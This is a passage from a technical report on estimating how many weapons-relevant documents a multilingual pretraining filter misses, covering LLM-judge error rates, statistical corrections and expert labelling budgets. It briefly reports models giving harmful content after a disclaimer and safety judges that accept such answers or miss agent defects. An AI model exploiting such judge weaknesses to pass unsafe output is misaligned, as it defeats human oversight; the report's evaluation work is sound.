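Vij and colleagues compared a model's judgments with those of human annotators in ten languages. Two open-weight models answered up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around safeguards (jailbreaking). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, as did human annotators. The judge and the humans disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The rate was between 8% and 9% in both French and Farsi, just under 7% in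 Korean, and 5% or less in English, Kiswahili, Malay and Cantonese. Disagreement was not always higher in languages with less digital text, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The Cantonese figure is not comparable with the others because the Cantonese test left out jailbreaking, the category with the most disagreements in every non-English language that included it. The test was also a single run with one judge and few annotators, so small differences between languages may mean little.

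The judge and human annotators disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it. Reviewers of the Cantonese answers found a related fault in the judge, which accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas as long as they contained no detailed steps.

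Web documents have warnings too. A page on heart tablets might tell readers to ask their doctor, then explain how to double the dose. If a judge gives the warning too much weight, it will miss such targets and make recall look too high. The team can instruct the judge to ignore disclaimers, then test the instruction by adding a disclaimer to known targets and checking whether the labels change.

Yoon and colleagues got better agreement between their judge, GPT-5-mini, and native speakers. The judge chose the more helpful of two answers, and one native speaker per language did the same for about 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither the judge nor the person called a tie, they picked the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. But Yoon and colleagues also used the judge in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, where no native speaker checked it.

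That gap is common in published work. Of 650 papers on LLM judges in a large archive of language research, the survey found only 33 that fitted its focus on multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, Mendonca and colleagues built a judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource languages.

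Where researchers did check, agreement was often weak. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's in ten Indian languages. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.49 when the judge chose between two answers, with very low agreement in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It averaged 0.31 when the judge scored single answers, with particularly low agreement in Bengali and Odia. Sato and colleagues had a smaller model score translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and its scores had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.52 with human scores. Watts and colleagues did find that GPT-4's overall ranking of the models was close to the human one. Their judge, like the one Yoon and colleagues used after translation, was more reliable on averages than on single items, but labelling rare targets depends on single items.

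Another way to test a judge is to give it the same item in many languages and see whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) did this for 25 languages, treating each language as a separate labeller. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged about 0.3. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.54 on yes/no verdicts on one dataset and 0.32 on graded verdicts on another. A model tuned specifically for multilingual use was not clearly better.

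Checking whether a judge gives a document and its translation the same label needs no native experts, but a judge can be consistently wrong. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a judge had its highest consistency, a kappa of 0.55, on a set of exam questions where its accuracy was 56%. On a set of story endings, its accuracy was 74% but its kappa was only 0.24. Taking a majority vote across languages didn't reliably help either, and on two of the six datasets it cut accuracy from 59% to 49% and from 67% to 50%. A team could therefore use inconsistency between a document and its translation to pick out doubtful cases for a human reader, but it shouldn't treat consistency as evidence that a label is right.

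### How far this evidence applies to web documents

Nearly all of these judges assessed text that a model had just written in response to a prompt. The survey excludes annotation, where a model labels text that already exists. Labelling a corpus is annotation, which is easier in one respect for both judges and people because it only requires applying a written definition. Most of the judges in the survey were older models, and current ones probably read these languages better.

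In other ways, labelling a corpus is harder. Web documents are longer and messier than model answers, and contain more dialect. Targets are also far rarer. In the joint testing exercise, people found about 15% of one model's answers unacceptable and 26% of the other's, so there were many chances to observe both kinds of error. On the invented corpus's kept documents, a judge's labels are useful on their own only if its false-alarm rate is far below 1%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms, and the exercise had at most about 1,400 answers per language.

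So the published figures are most useful as warnings about particular faults and languages. A team can't use them to predict how sensitive a judge will be on the team's own documents.

### Validating a substitute where native experts exist

A team with two native experts in Spanish and none in Vietnamese can test its substitute for expert labelling in Spanish first. Both experts label the same documents without seeing each other's labels or the substitute's. Where they disagree, they discuss the document and settle on an answer. The team also measures how often the experts agreed before discussion, because the substitute can't be expected to match them better than they match each other.

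The test needs a good number of targets, which are easiest to find among the documents the filter removed. If the Spanish corpus resembles the invented one, 24% of those documents are targets, so the experts would find 100 targets in about 420 documents. But the filter caught these targets, and the substitute will work mostly on documents the filter kept. In the second scorer's top group of kept documents, 1.44% are targets, so finding 100 takes about 7,000 reads, or nearly 120 hours for each expert at a minute per document. A team without that much expert time could take some targets from the removed documents and some from the kept ones, as long as it reports sensitivity separately for each.

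If the substitute recognises 90 of the 100 targets, the exact interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%. The roughly 6,900 harmless documents that the experts also read are just as valuable, because they show how often the substitute raises false alarms. If it raised none on those documents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 43 in 100,000 on its false-alarm rate. That limit is still more than five times the rate of real targets in the kept pile. The cheapest way to remove false alarms is to have a second substitute check every document that the first one flags. This can't recover targets that the first one missed, so the second should also read a random sample of the documents the first one cleared.

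None of this shows that the substitute works in Vietnamese. The Frontier Model Forum advises validating LLM judges separately for each language and cultural context, and the evidence above supports this. The judge in the joint testing exercise disagreed with people more than twice as often in Japanese as in French. The best judge can also differ by language. In a study by Cruz Blandón and colleagues that the survey covers, a GPT model was the best judge in English, while a Qwen model was slightly better in German, French and Spanish. The problem is more obvious with human substitutes, because the Vietnamese reader is a different person from the Spanish one. Languages with native experts are also mostly those with the most text, where translators and judges are probably at their best, so a good result in Spanish is likely to overstate how well the method works in languages with less text.

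A substitute that fails in Spanish will probably fail in Vietnamese too, so a test in Spanish can rule out bad methods with little effort. A checklist can be validated in two parts. English-speaking experts can use English documents to test whether its rule reproduces the written definition, because that is largely independent of language. Each language then needs its own test of whether readers answer the questions correctly. One way is to have two readers answer separately and compare their answers, though both may misunderstand the same thing.

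For the other substitutes, the team can hide translated documents with known labels among the real Vietnamese ones and see how the substitute labels them. If it marks 30 of 40 hidden targets harmless, it doesn't work in Vietnamese. If it labels all 40 correctly, it can recognise targets in translated Vietnamese, which may well be easier than recognising them in a forum post.

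## Correcting estimates when labels are wrong

When targets are rare, even an excellent substitute labeller can ruin an estimate of recall. Suppose an LLM judge recognises 90% of targets (its sensitivity) and 99.9% of other documents (its specificity). The team has it label 100,000 random documents from the kept pile of the invented corpus:

| | In the sample | Labelled as targets |
|---|---|---|
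| Targets | 8 | 7.2 |
| Other documents | 99,992 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 107 |

Scaling the judge's labels up to all the text the filter kept gives about 10,700 missed targets instead of 800, which lowers estimated recall from 60% to 10%.

Nearly all of this error comes from false alarms. If the judge had perfect sensitivity and the same specificity, it would flag 108 documents, and estimated recall would still be 10%. If it instead had perfect specificity and 90% sensitivity, it would flag 7.2 documents on average, and estimated recall would be 62.5%. A native expert who read the 100,000 documents and mislabelled one harmless document in 1,000 would also estimate recall at about 10%.

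Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the error when a target is rare:

relative error ≈ false-alarm rate / prevalence − (miss rate + false-alarm rate)

If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. If the labeller also catches only 90% of the content that breaks the rule, the estimate is about 90% too high. With the same error rates, the estimate for the invented kept pile would be about 1,240% too high. Missed targets can lower an estimate by at most 100%, but false alarms can raise it without limit, so Pinterest tunes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms.

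False alarms also distort recall when a team labels a sample of the whole corpus and counts how many of the labelled targets the filter removed. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulates this for medical diagnosis, with a language model labelling the test cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the labels have perfect sensitivity but 95% specificity. The model would then label 145 patients as having the condition, and a perfect diagnostic system would seem to catch only 69% of them. Targets in the invented corpus are 500 times rarer than that, so the same specificity would make measured recall much lower still.

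A judge can also look accurate because its errors cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr estimated that 43.0% of a set of tweets were hateful, which exactly matched the human labels. But it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others. These errors balanced only because hateful tweets were so common in that set. A judge with the same error rates would flag about 24% of the kept pile even if almost none of it were weapons-relevant, so a team that tests its judge on a balanced set has to check each error rate separately.

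### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the judge's labels to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. Let *e* be the true elusion rate, *p* the share of documents that the judge flags, *s* its sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge flags some real targets and some other documents:

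p = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)

Collecting the terms with *e* gives p = (s + c − 1) × e + (1 − c), and therefore

e = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, p is 0.0010719, so e = 0.0000719 / 0.899 = 0.00008, or 8 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

The correction works well where targets are common. If the same judge labels the 5,000 removed documents, it flags about 1,084, and the formula corrects this to the true count of 1,200. A small error in the assumed specificity barely changes the result. If the team knows only that specificity is between 99.85% and 99.95%, the corrected count is between 1,198 and 1,202.

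On the kept pile, the same uncertainty makes the result useless:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected number of missed targets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | below zero | 100% |
| 99.89% | below zero | 100% |
| 99.90% | 800 | 60% |
| 99.91% | 1,910 | 39% |
| 99.95% | 6,360 | 16% |

The formula subtracts the 100 expected false alarms from the 107 flagged documents. If the team's false alarm rate is off by 10 per 100,000, the resulting error is larger than the number the team wants to estimate.

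Measuring specificity more precisely takes too much expert reading. To know the false-alarm rate to within 4 per 100,000, which is half the elusion rate, the team would need expert labels on about 2.4 million harmless documents. That is roughly a quarter of the kept pile, and an expert with time to read that much could search the pile for targets directly. Even if specificity were known exactly, a sample of 100,000 would be too small, because the number of false alarms in it varies by about 10 from one sample to the next. The judge would have to label the whole kept pile, and even then the 95% interval for recall would run from 54% to 67%.

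*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a rule for dividing the expert's test labels between target and harmless documents. For the invented kept pile, variance would be lowest with about 1,300 harmless documents for every target. Most test sets contain similar numbers of both, so they measure sensitivity fairly well but specificity very badly.

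Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest items that are not in a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Rounding up to zero is sensible there, but in a filter test it would mean reporting 100% recall. With three errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

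The correction also cannot help when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked automated agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, although people had confirmed 23, and no formula could recover them from zero flags. The paper also warns against combining error rates measured on different units. If a team measures sensitivity on single paragraphs, it can't use the result to correct labels on whole documents.

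The formula also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same on the test documents as on the documents being labelled. Dobi and colleagues report that the content Pinterest's judge wrongly flags is usually borderline. A filter team that measured specificity on plainly harmless text, such as recipes and football reports, would therefore probably underestimate the false alarms on pharmacy pages. Pinterest avoids this problem by checking a random subsample of the items it uses for the estimate.

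*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set of judge error rates can be used to test several models, provided the judge behaves the same way on all of them. That is doubtful for successive versions of a filter. An improved filter removes more of the easy targets, so the targets left in the kept text are harder, and the same judge is likely to have lower sensitivity on them.

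### An expert who reads only the flagged documents

The team can have a biosecurity expert find the false alarms instead of guessing how many there are. The judge labels the same 100,000 random documents, and the expert reads only the 107 or so that it flags, in translation if necessary. The expert rejects the 100 false alarms and confirms about 7 targets. At a minute per document, this takes under two hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to read all 100,000.

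The estimate of missed targets is then

missed targets ≈ kept documents × (confirmed targets / documents screened) / sensitivity

At a labeling sensitivity of 90%, the 7 confirmed targets imply that the filter missed about 780 targets and has a recall of 61%. The exact interval for the 7 finds gives a recall between 43% and 79%. An expert who read all 100,000 documents without error would have narrowed that range only to 43% to 78%.

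Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, in which a cheap measurement covers many cases and an expensive one covers a chosen subset. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes using it on medical records, where an algorithm classifies every patient and people check only some of the charts.

Because the expert's work depends on the number of flags, the judge can screen far more than 100,000 documents. If it screens the whole kept pile, it flags about 10,700 documents, including 720 targets. The expert could read all of them in about 180 hours, or read a random 2,000 and find about 134 targets. The second option puts the filter's recall between 56% and 64% if the judge's sensitivity is exactly 90%. This range is far narrower than reading random documents without the judge can give, but the judge's sensitivity remains the main uncertainty.

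### The targets that the judge misses

The expert never reads targets that the judge labels as harmless, so the two-phase estimate depends on knowing how many there are. If the expert confirms 720 targets in the whole kept pile, recall depends on the judge's sensitivity as follows:

| Judge's sensitivity | Missed targets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 720 | 62.5% |
| 90% | 800 | 60% |
| 70% | 1,030 | 54% |
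| 50% | 1,440 | 45% |
| 25% | 2,880 | 29% |

Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, recall can't be higher than 62.5%, whatever the judge missed. The method can therefore show that a filter is poor without any test of the judge, but to show that a filter is good, the team needs evidence about sensitivity, which could be very low in some languages. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models missed on average about 37 of 46 hateful Bengali posts. If the judge found only 20% of the invented targets, the expert would confirm 160, and a team that still assumed 90% sensitivity would estimate recall at 87%.

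A random check of the unflagged documents measures the misses directly, but a small check leaves wide uncertainty. If the expert reads 3,000 and finds no targets, the rest could still contain about 10,000 by the rule of three. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 7% and the filter's recall as low as 10%. To show that the judge finds at least half of the targets, the expert would have to read about 42,000 unflagged documents and find no targets. A check of 3,000 is still worthwhile because it could reveal a gross failure, such as a dialect in which the judge labels everything harmless.

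A test set of known targets gives a much narrower range for the filter's recall. If the judge recognises 90 of 100 targets, as the substitute did in the Spanish example, recall is between 58% and 61%. But this range is valid only if the known targets are as hard to recognise as the ones the filter missed.

The known targets should also go through the whole process, including translation and expert review. If the judge flags 90% of targets and the expert confirms 90% of those from the translation, the process finds 81%. A team that divided by 90% instead of 81% would overestimate recall.

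The expert can also check unflagged documents where misses are most likely. In the invented corpus, the 50,000 kept documents that a second scorer ranks highest contain 720 missed targets. The judge flags 648 of them and about 50 other documents, and the expert reads every flagged document. The expert then reads a random 2,000 of the unflagged documents in the group and finds about 3 more targets. By the exact interval, the judge missed between 15 and 216 targets in the group, so its sensitivity there is between 75% and 98%, and the group contains 663 to 864 targets. Reading 2,700 random documents from the group without the judge takes the same time but gives a wider range for the number of targets, 510 to 990. The check covers only this group and gives no information about targets that both the scorer and the judge fail to recognise.

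### Errors by the people who check

These calculations assume that the expert never confirms a false alarm. But the judge's false alarms are likely to include borderline documents, which are the hardest for a person to label. If the expert confirms 5 of the 100 false alarms, the sample will have 12 confirmed targets instead of 7, and estimated recall will fall to about 47%. This error is much smaller than the judge's own, and a second expert can check the dozen confirmed documents in a few minutes.

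Lawyers have plenty of evidence on how often people disagree about which documents are relevant. In one case described in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026), ordinary reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had accepted. A search that returned exactly the documents the expert considered relevant would therefore have had a recall of 39% when measured against the reviewers' labels. The paper notes that disagreement doesn't make either review unreasonable. However, Grossman and Cormack, in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, conclude from the 2009 TREC Legal Track that most such inconsistency comes from human error and a smaller part from real ambiguity.

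In that evaluation, assessors labelled samples of documents, and the competing teams could appeal the labels to a senior lawyer, whose reading of the request was final. No team had a reason to appeal when an assessor wrongly rejected a relevant document that none of them had found. Those errors stayed in the data and probably made every team's recall look too high. The two-phase method also leaves such errors uncorrected, because the expert corrects the judge only on documents the judge has flagged.

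In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010) proposed that the senior lawyer should instead check a sample of the assessors' labels, so that the evaluators could estimate the assessors' error rates and adjust the results. When the 2010 track tried this, the lawyers judged appealed documents without seeing the teams' arguments, so that they couldn't tell appealed documents from sampled ones. Only 38% of appeals succeeded, compared with 78% the year before. The arguments may have helped the lawyers notice something they would otherwise have missed, or may have changed the lawyers' idea of what counted as relevant.

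Showing an expert the judge's reasons for flagging a document may help them find the relevant passage faster, but it may also make them agree too readily. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards it. The team could have the expert label each document without the reasons, then read the reasons and record any change to the label.

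People who look for something rare tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more of it, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). An expert who has read 2,500 unflagged documents without finding a target is in this position. A majority vote may not remove the bias, because several labellers with the same experience can all develop it. Mixing known targets into the unflagged documents keeps the expert alert and measures how many the expert misses.

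Label errors distort the estimate most where each sampled document stands for many others. If the team reads 2,000 documents from below the scorer's top group, a labeller with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about two, adding almost 10,000 false targets to the estimate. When an estimate at Pinterest rises suddenly, Dobi and colleagues rerun the labelling and send the flagged items that most affect the estimate to an expert. A filter team should routinely run the same checks on any target found in a lightly sampled group.

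### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference needs only the average difference between the machine's labels and trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few real measurements. With labels of 1 for a target and 0 for anything else, the estimate is

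elusion rate ≈ average judge label on all documents − average of (judge label − expert label) on the expert's sample

The second term, which they call the rectifier, measures how far the judge's labels are off on average. The judge can be biased in any way, and its errors need not be constant from one kind of document to another. The method requires only that the expert's sample is random and that nobody used it to train the judge. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

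1.96 × √(variance of (judge − expert) / n + variance of judge labels / N)

where the expert labels *n* documents and the judge labels *N*. Since *N* is very large, the first term determines the width. The interval is narrower than one from the expert's labels alone if the difference between the two labels varies less than the expert's labels do.

That condition often fails when targets are rare. In the kept pile, the expert marks 8 of every 100,000 documents as targets, but the judge disagrees with the expert on about 101. Using the judge's labels therefore gives a worse estimate than the expert's labels alone, with almost 13 times the variance.

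A later version multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable choice makes its variance no larger than with human labels alone. If the judge is poor, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will rely almost entirely on the expert. The gain depends on the judge's false alarms. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, these are the random expert reads that would match 100,000 without a judge:

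| Judge's false alarms per 100,000 | Reads with the original method | Reads with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,260,000 | 94,000 |
| 10 | 135,000 | 62,000 |
| 1 | 23,000 | 21,000 |

The judge in the example would save only 6% of the reading. A judge with a specificity of 99.999% would save nearly 80%, but the interval would be hard to trust. A random sample of 21,000 documents has about a 15% chance of containing any target that the judge missed. If it contains none, the calculation treats the judge's sensitivity as perfect and the interval is too narrow. The usual interval is valid only when the sample is large enough to contain several false positives and several missed targets. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that are valid for samples of any size, but with so few targets these would probably be very wide.

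The method becomes much more useful when the expert reads some documents with a higher probability than others. If π is a document's chance of selection, the estimate becomes

missed targets ≈ documents flagged by the judge − sum of (judge label − expert label) / π over the documents read

Suppose the expert reads every flagged document (so π = 1 for those) and a random 3,000 of the rest. The judge flagged 10,714 documents and the expert rejects 9,994, which leaves 720 targets. Each target found among the 3,000 adds about 3,300 to that count. This is the two-phase method again, with a random check in place of an assumed sensitivity. The estimate is unbiased, but in about 98% of cases the expert finds no targets in the random sample and estimated recall is 62.5%. In the other 2%, estimated recall drops to about 23%. Dividing by a sensitivity from a test set gives a steadier estimate but requires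 trusting the test set.

Recent work has mostly looked for better ways to choose which documents the expert reads. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, studied essays scored by machine and partly rescored by people, and assigned more of the rescoring to groups where the machine's errors vary most. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, proposed sampling by group to check a language model's judgments of search results. Active inference instead calculates the best probability of selecting each item. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that these probabilities depend on quantities the team must estimate from the same data, which complicates the confidence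 interval. For a filter, the simple rule of reading every flagged document, or a large random share of them, probably captures most of the benefit.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that the basic method of prediction-powered inference (PPI) is one that survey statisticians already used, as Angelopoulos and colleagues had acknowledged. In a survey, the carefully measured cases come from the population under study. PPI can also draw its trusted labels from a separate pool, and the paper raises the question of whether the two pools measure the same thing. For a hazard filter they often won't, for example when the trusted labels are on Spanish documents and the judge's labels are on Vietnamese ones.

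## Dividing a labelling budget among languages and reporting the result

A corpus in 40 languages needs 40 estimates of recall, all from the same few experts. Trusted labels in Spanish reveal little about recall in Vietnamese, so a team must either spend some expert time on each language or report which languages it has not measured. How to divide the time depends on whether the team mainly wants to know how much weapons-relevant text the filter misses in total or how well it works in each language.

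### Three languages and 100 hours

Suppose that one biosecurity expert, who reads translations, has 100 hours, enough for 6,000 documents at a minute each. The corpus has three languages, and the middle one is the invented corpus:

| | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Targets | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Missed targets | 2,000 | 800 | 140 |
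| Shortlist of kept documents | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

A second scorer has drawn up each shortlist. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the shortlists contain every missed target, that the expert makes no mistakes, and that the team already knows how many removed documents are targets. (In practice, some of the reading has to go to documents outside the shortlists.) The table below gives the standard error of each language's recall, in percentage points, under four ways of dividing the 6,000 reads:

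| Rule | Reads (large / middle / small) | Standard error of recall | Standard error of total missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2,000 / 2,000 / 2,000 | 3.2 / 4.1 / 2.1 | 720 |
| By corpus size | 5,405 / 541 / 54 | 1.9 / 8.0 / 16.7 | 520 |
| By expected missed targets | 4,082 / 1,632 / 286 | 2.2 / 4.6 / 7.1 | 520 |
| Equal precision | 1,846 / 3,056 / 1,098 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 3.3 | 740 |

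Dividing the budget in proportion to corpus size works well for estimating the total, because most missed targets are in the large language. But with only 54 reads in the small language, the team would find no targets 22% of the time, and would then estimate perfect recall for its worst language. Dividing the budget in proportion to expected missed targets estimates the total equally well and also gives a usable figure for the small language.

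Equal shares work well in this example, partly because 2,000 reads cover 40% of the small language's shortlist. But with 40 languages, each would get 150 reads, enough to find only two or three missed targets in the middle language.

The equal-precision rule comes from survey statistics. *An eigenproblem approach to optimal equal-precision sample allocation in subpopulations* (2015) addresses how to divide a fixed sample so that every subpopulation's estimate has the same relative error. *More with Less* (2026) gives an example without such a rule, in which a sample allocated for national figures gave unemployment estimates with a relative error of 2.9% nationally but 13.5% in the worst subgroup, where the target was 8%. Meeting every target required a sample of 91,308, and a common compromise allocation with a sample of 68,697 still missed the target for unemployment.

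The best rule depends on the decision. A developer that wants to know how much hazardous text will reach the model needs the total across languages. Deciding which blocklists to repair requires a figure for each language, because the filter could barely work in one of them without this being apparent from the total.

### Guessing before measuring

Dividing reads by expected missed targets requires guessing what the team wants to measure, as does optimal allocation among score groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that giving each group a share proportional to its size is best for a guarantee that assumes nothing about how much the groups vary. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead assigns labels one at a time and updates its estimates of the variation as they come in.

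A translated test set could supply the first guess, since

expected missed targets = removed targets × (1 − recall) / recall

The filter removed 60 targets in the small language. If its recall on translated documents is 75%, the formula predicts 20 missed targets instead of 140, and the language gets about 43 reads instead of 286. A test that is too easy would therefore give too few reads to the language that most needs them.

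A minimum number of reads for every language prevents this. The team could set it at the number of reads expected to find about ten targets if recall were 50%. At that recall, the small language would have 60 missed targets on a shortlist of 5,000, so its minimum would be about 830 reads. The team can divide the rest of the budget according to each language's expected missed targets. The minimum probably makes the total only slightly less precise. On one dataset in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), moving human labels towards groups with more predicted variation reduced the mean squared error by only 3% with one judge model and 7% with another.

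### Coverage tiers

With dozens of languages, even a minimum for each may use up the whole budget. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of coverage for evaluations of finished models, and these could carry over to filters:

| Tier | The Forum's proposal | A possible equivalent for filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full capability in high-priority languages | Samples of kept documents with expert labels, native test documents, and a separate interval for each language |
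| 2 | Basic capability in additional languages | A translated test set, and an LLM judge whose flagged documents an expert reads in translation |
| 3 | A minimum safety floor and targeted research for low-resource languages | Planted stand-in documents, a check on language identification, and a stricter filter setting |

The Forum would choose the top tier by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources. For a filter, the number of speakers matters less than the amount of relevant text in the corpus. A language with few speakers may have a large technical literature online, and a model might learn from that literature and use it to answer in English. The Forum makes a similar exception for jailbreak testing, where it wants broader coverage because attackers can use any language, even one that few people normally use with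 the model.

In third-tier languages, where a developer can't measure recall, it could lower the classifier's threshold so that the filter removes more. But the filter would also discard more harmless text in languages that have little to begin with, and it still wouldn't catch documents that never reach the classifier. Languages should be able to move up a tier, for example when the filter misses most of the planted documents or the developer adds a large new source of text.

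The choice of languages also tends to depend on which experts are available. Vij and colleagues report that the institutes in the joint testing exercise had native fluency in all ten of the languages they selected. That was sensible for an exercise, but languages chosen this way are not a random sample, so the average recall across them probably overstates recall in other languages.

### Partial pooling

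Even with tiers, some languages will have only a handful of finds. Government statisticians face the same problem when a national survey reaches just a few people in each county. They use small-area estimation, which improves each county's figure with information from other counties. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) calls this "borrowing strength" and explains that early methods pulled each county's average towards the state's. Researchers have begun to apply small-area estimation to AI evaluation. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that people evaluating AI often drop small groups or merge them into "other".

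For filters, the calculation works best on the log-odds of recall:

log-odds = ln(recall / (1 − recall))

A recall of 50% has log-odds of 0, and higher recall has positive log-odds. The simplest model assumes that each language's true log-odds equal the group's average plus a random deviation, with a standard deviation of τ. The pooled estimate is then

pooled log-odds = w × own log-odds + (1 − w) × group average

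w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where *s* is the standard error of the language's own log-odds. If the team knows the number of removed targets, *s* is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of missed targets it found. A language with many finds keeps its own estimate, and one with few moves towards the group. This is the Fay-Herriot model of 1979, applied to recall.

Suppose the small language belongs to a group with an average recall of 60% (log-odds 0.41) and a τ of 0.5, which puts about two-thirds of the group between 48% and 71%. The expert reads 286 documents, finds eight targets, and estimates a recall of 30% (log-odds −0.85). Here s² is 1/8 and w is 0.67, so

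pooled log-odds = 0.67 × (−0.85) + 0.33 × 0.41 = −0.43

This is a recall of 39%. If the expert had read only 71 documents and found two targets, the estimate from that language alone would still be 30%, but w would fall to 0.33 and the pooled estimate would be 50%.

### An unusual language made to look ordinary

The small language's true recall is 30%, so in both cases pooling moved the estimate away from the truth. With two finds, the pooled 95% interval of 31% to 69% is narrower than the language's own interval of 10% to 63%, but it excludes the true value. Pooling reduces the average error across many languages because most of them resemble their group, but it can increase the error for a language with much lower recall than its group, which is the kind a developer most needs to find.

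A central criticism of the standard model in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) is that the model shrinks a truly different area and a merely noisy one by the same proportion. Bhadra and Polson replace the normal distribution of deviations with a heavy-tailed one, the horseshoe, which pulls ordinary areas strongly towards the group but leaves an area almost unchanged if the evidence that it differs is strong. On Scottish lip cancer data, smoothing between neighbouring districts predicted held-out districts best, while the horseshoe identified the exceptional districts that smoothing had suppressed. A heavy tail can't help with a language that has only two finds, though, because two finds are weak evidence that the language differs from its group.

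Better information about each language may help more than a better distribution of labels. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 labels each. Pooling towards a common average barely improved on separate estimates, whose typical error was 8.2 percentage points. The error fell to 5.9 points when the pooling also used how difficult the questions were for earlier models and which benchmark each task came from. One could similarly predict a filter's recall in each language from, say, its recall on translated documents, the language's script and the amount of text available in the language.

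Languages could plausibly be grouped by amount of text as well. *DEPART* (2026) found that, for every model it examined, benchmark scores rose steadily from the languages with the fewest resources to those with the most. Grouping by language family alone could put a well-resourced language with a neglected relative and make results for the neglected one look better than they are.

Because of these risks, a team should publish or pass on a language's own estimate next to the pooled one. When the two differ by a lot, it makes sense to label more documents in that language. The model can also produce an estimate for a language with no labels, but that estimate is a prediction, so the team should list the language as unmeasured.

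### What counts as a language's corpus

All these figures assume that the team knows which documents belong to each language, but a language's corpus is whatever the pipeline's language identifier has assigned to it. The identifier gives each guess a confidence score, and the pipeline drops documents below a threshold. *FineWeb2* (2025), which built web corpora for more than a thousand languages, found that the best threshold varied by language. For Arabic and Russian, models performed best when trained on text with scores above 0.8. For Swahili the best threshold was around 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents. Changing the threshold changes the size of the corpus and the number of targets in it, so recall can change even if the filter stays the same.

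Identifiers also make more mistakes on web text than their usual tests suggest. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label lines from the web in 109 languages and tested eight identifiers on them. GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, had an average F1 of 69% across the languages it covers, compared with 96.5% on professionally translated sentences. Verification bias may inflate even the web scores, because the speakers labelled only text that an existing identifier had already assigned to their language.

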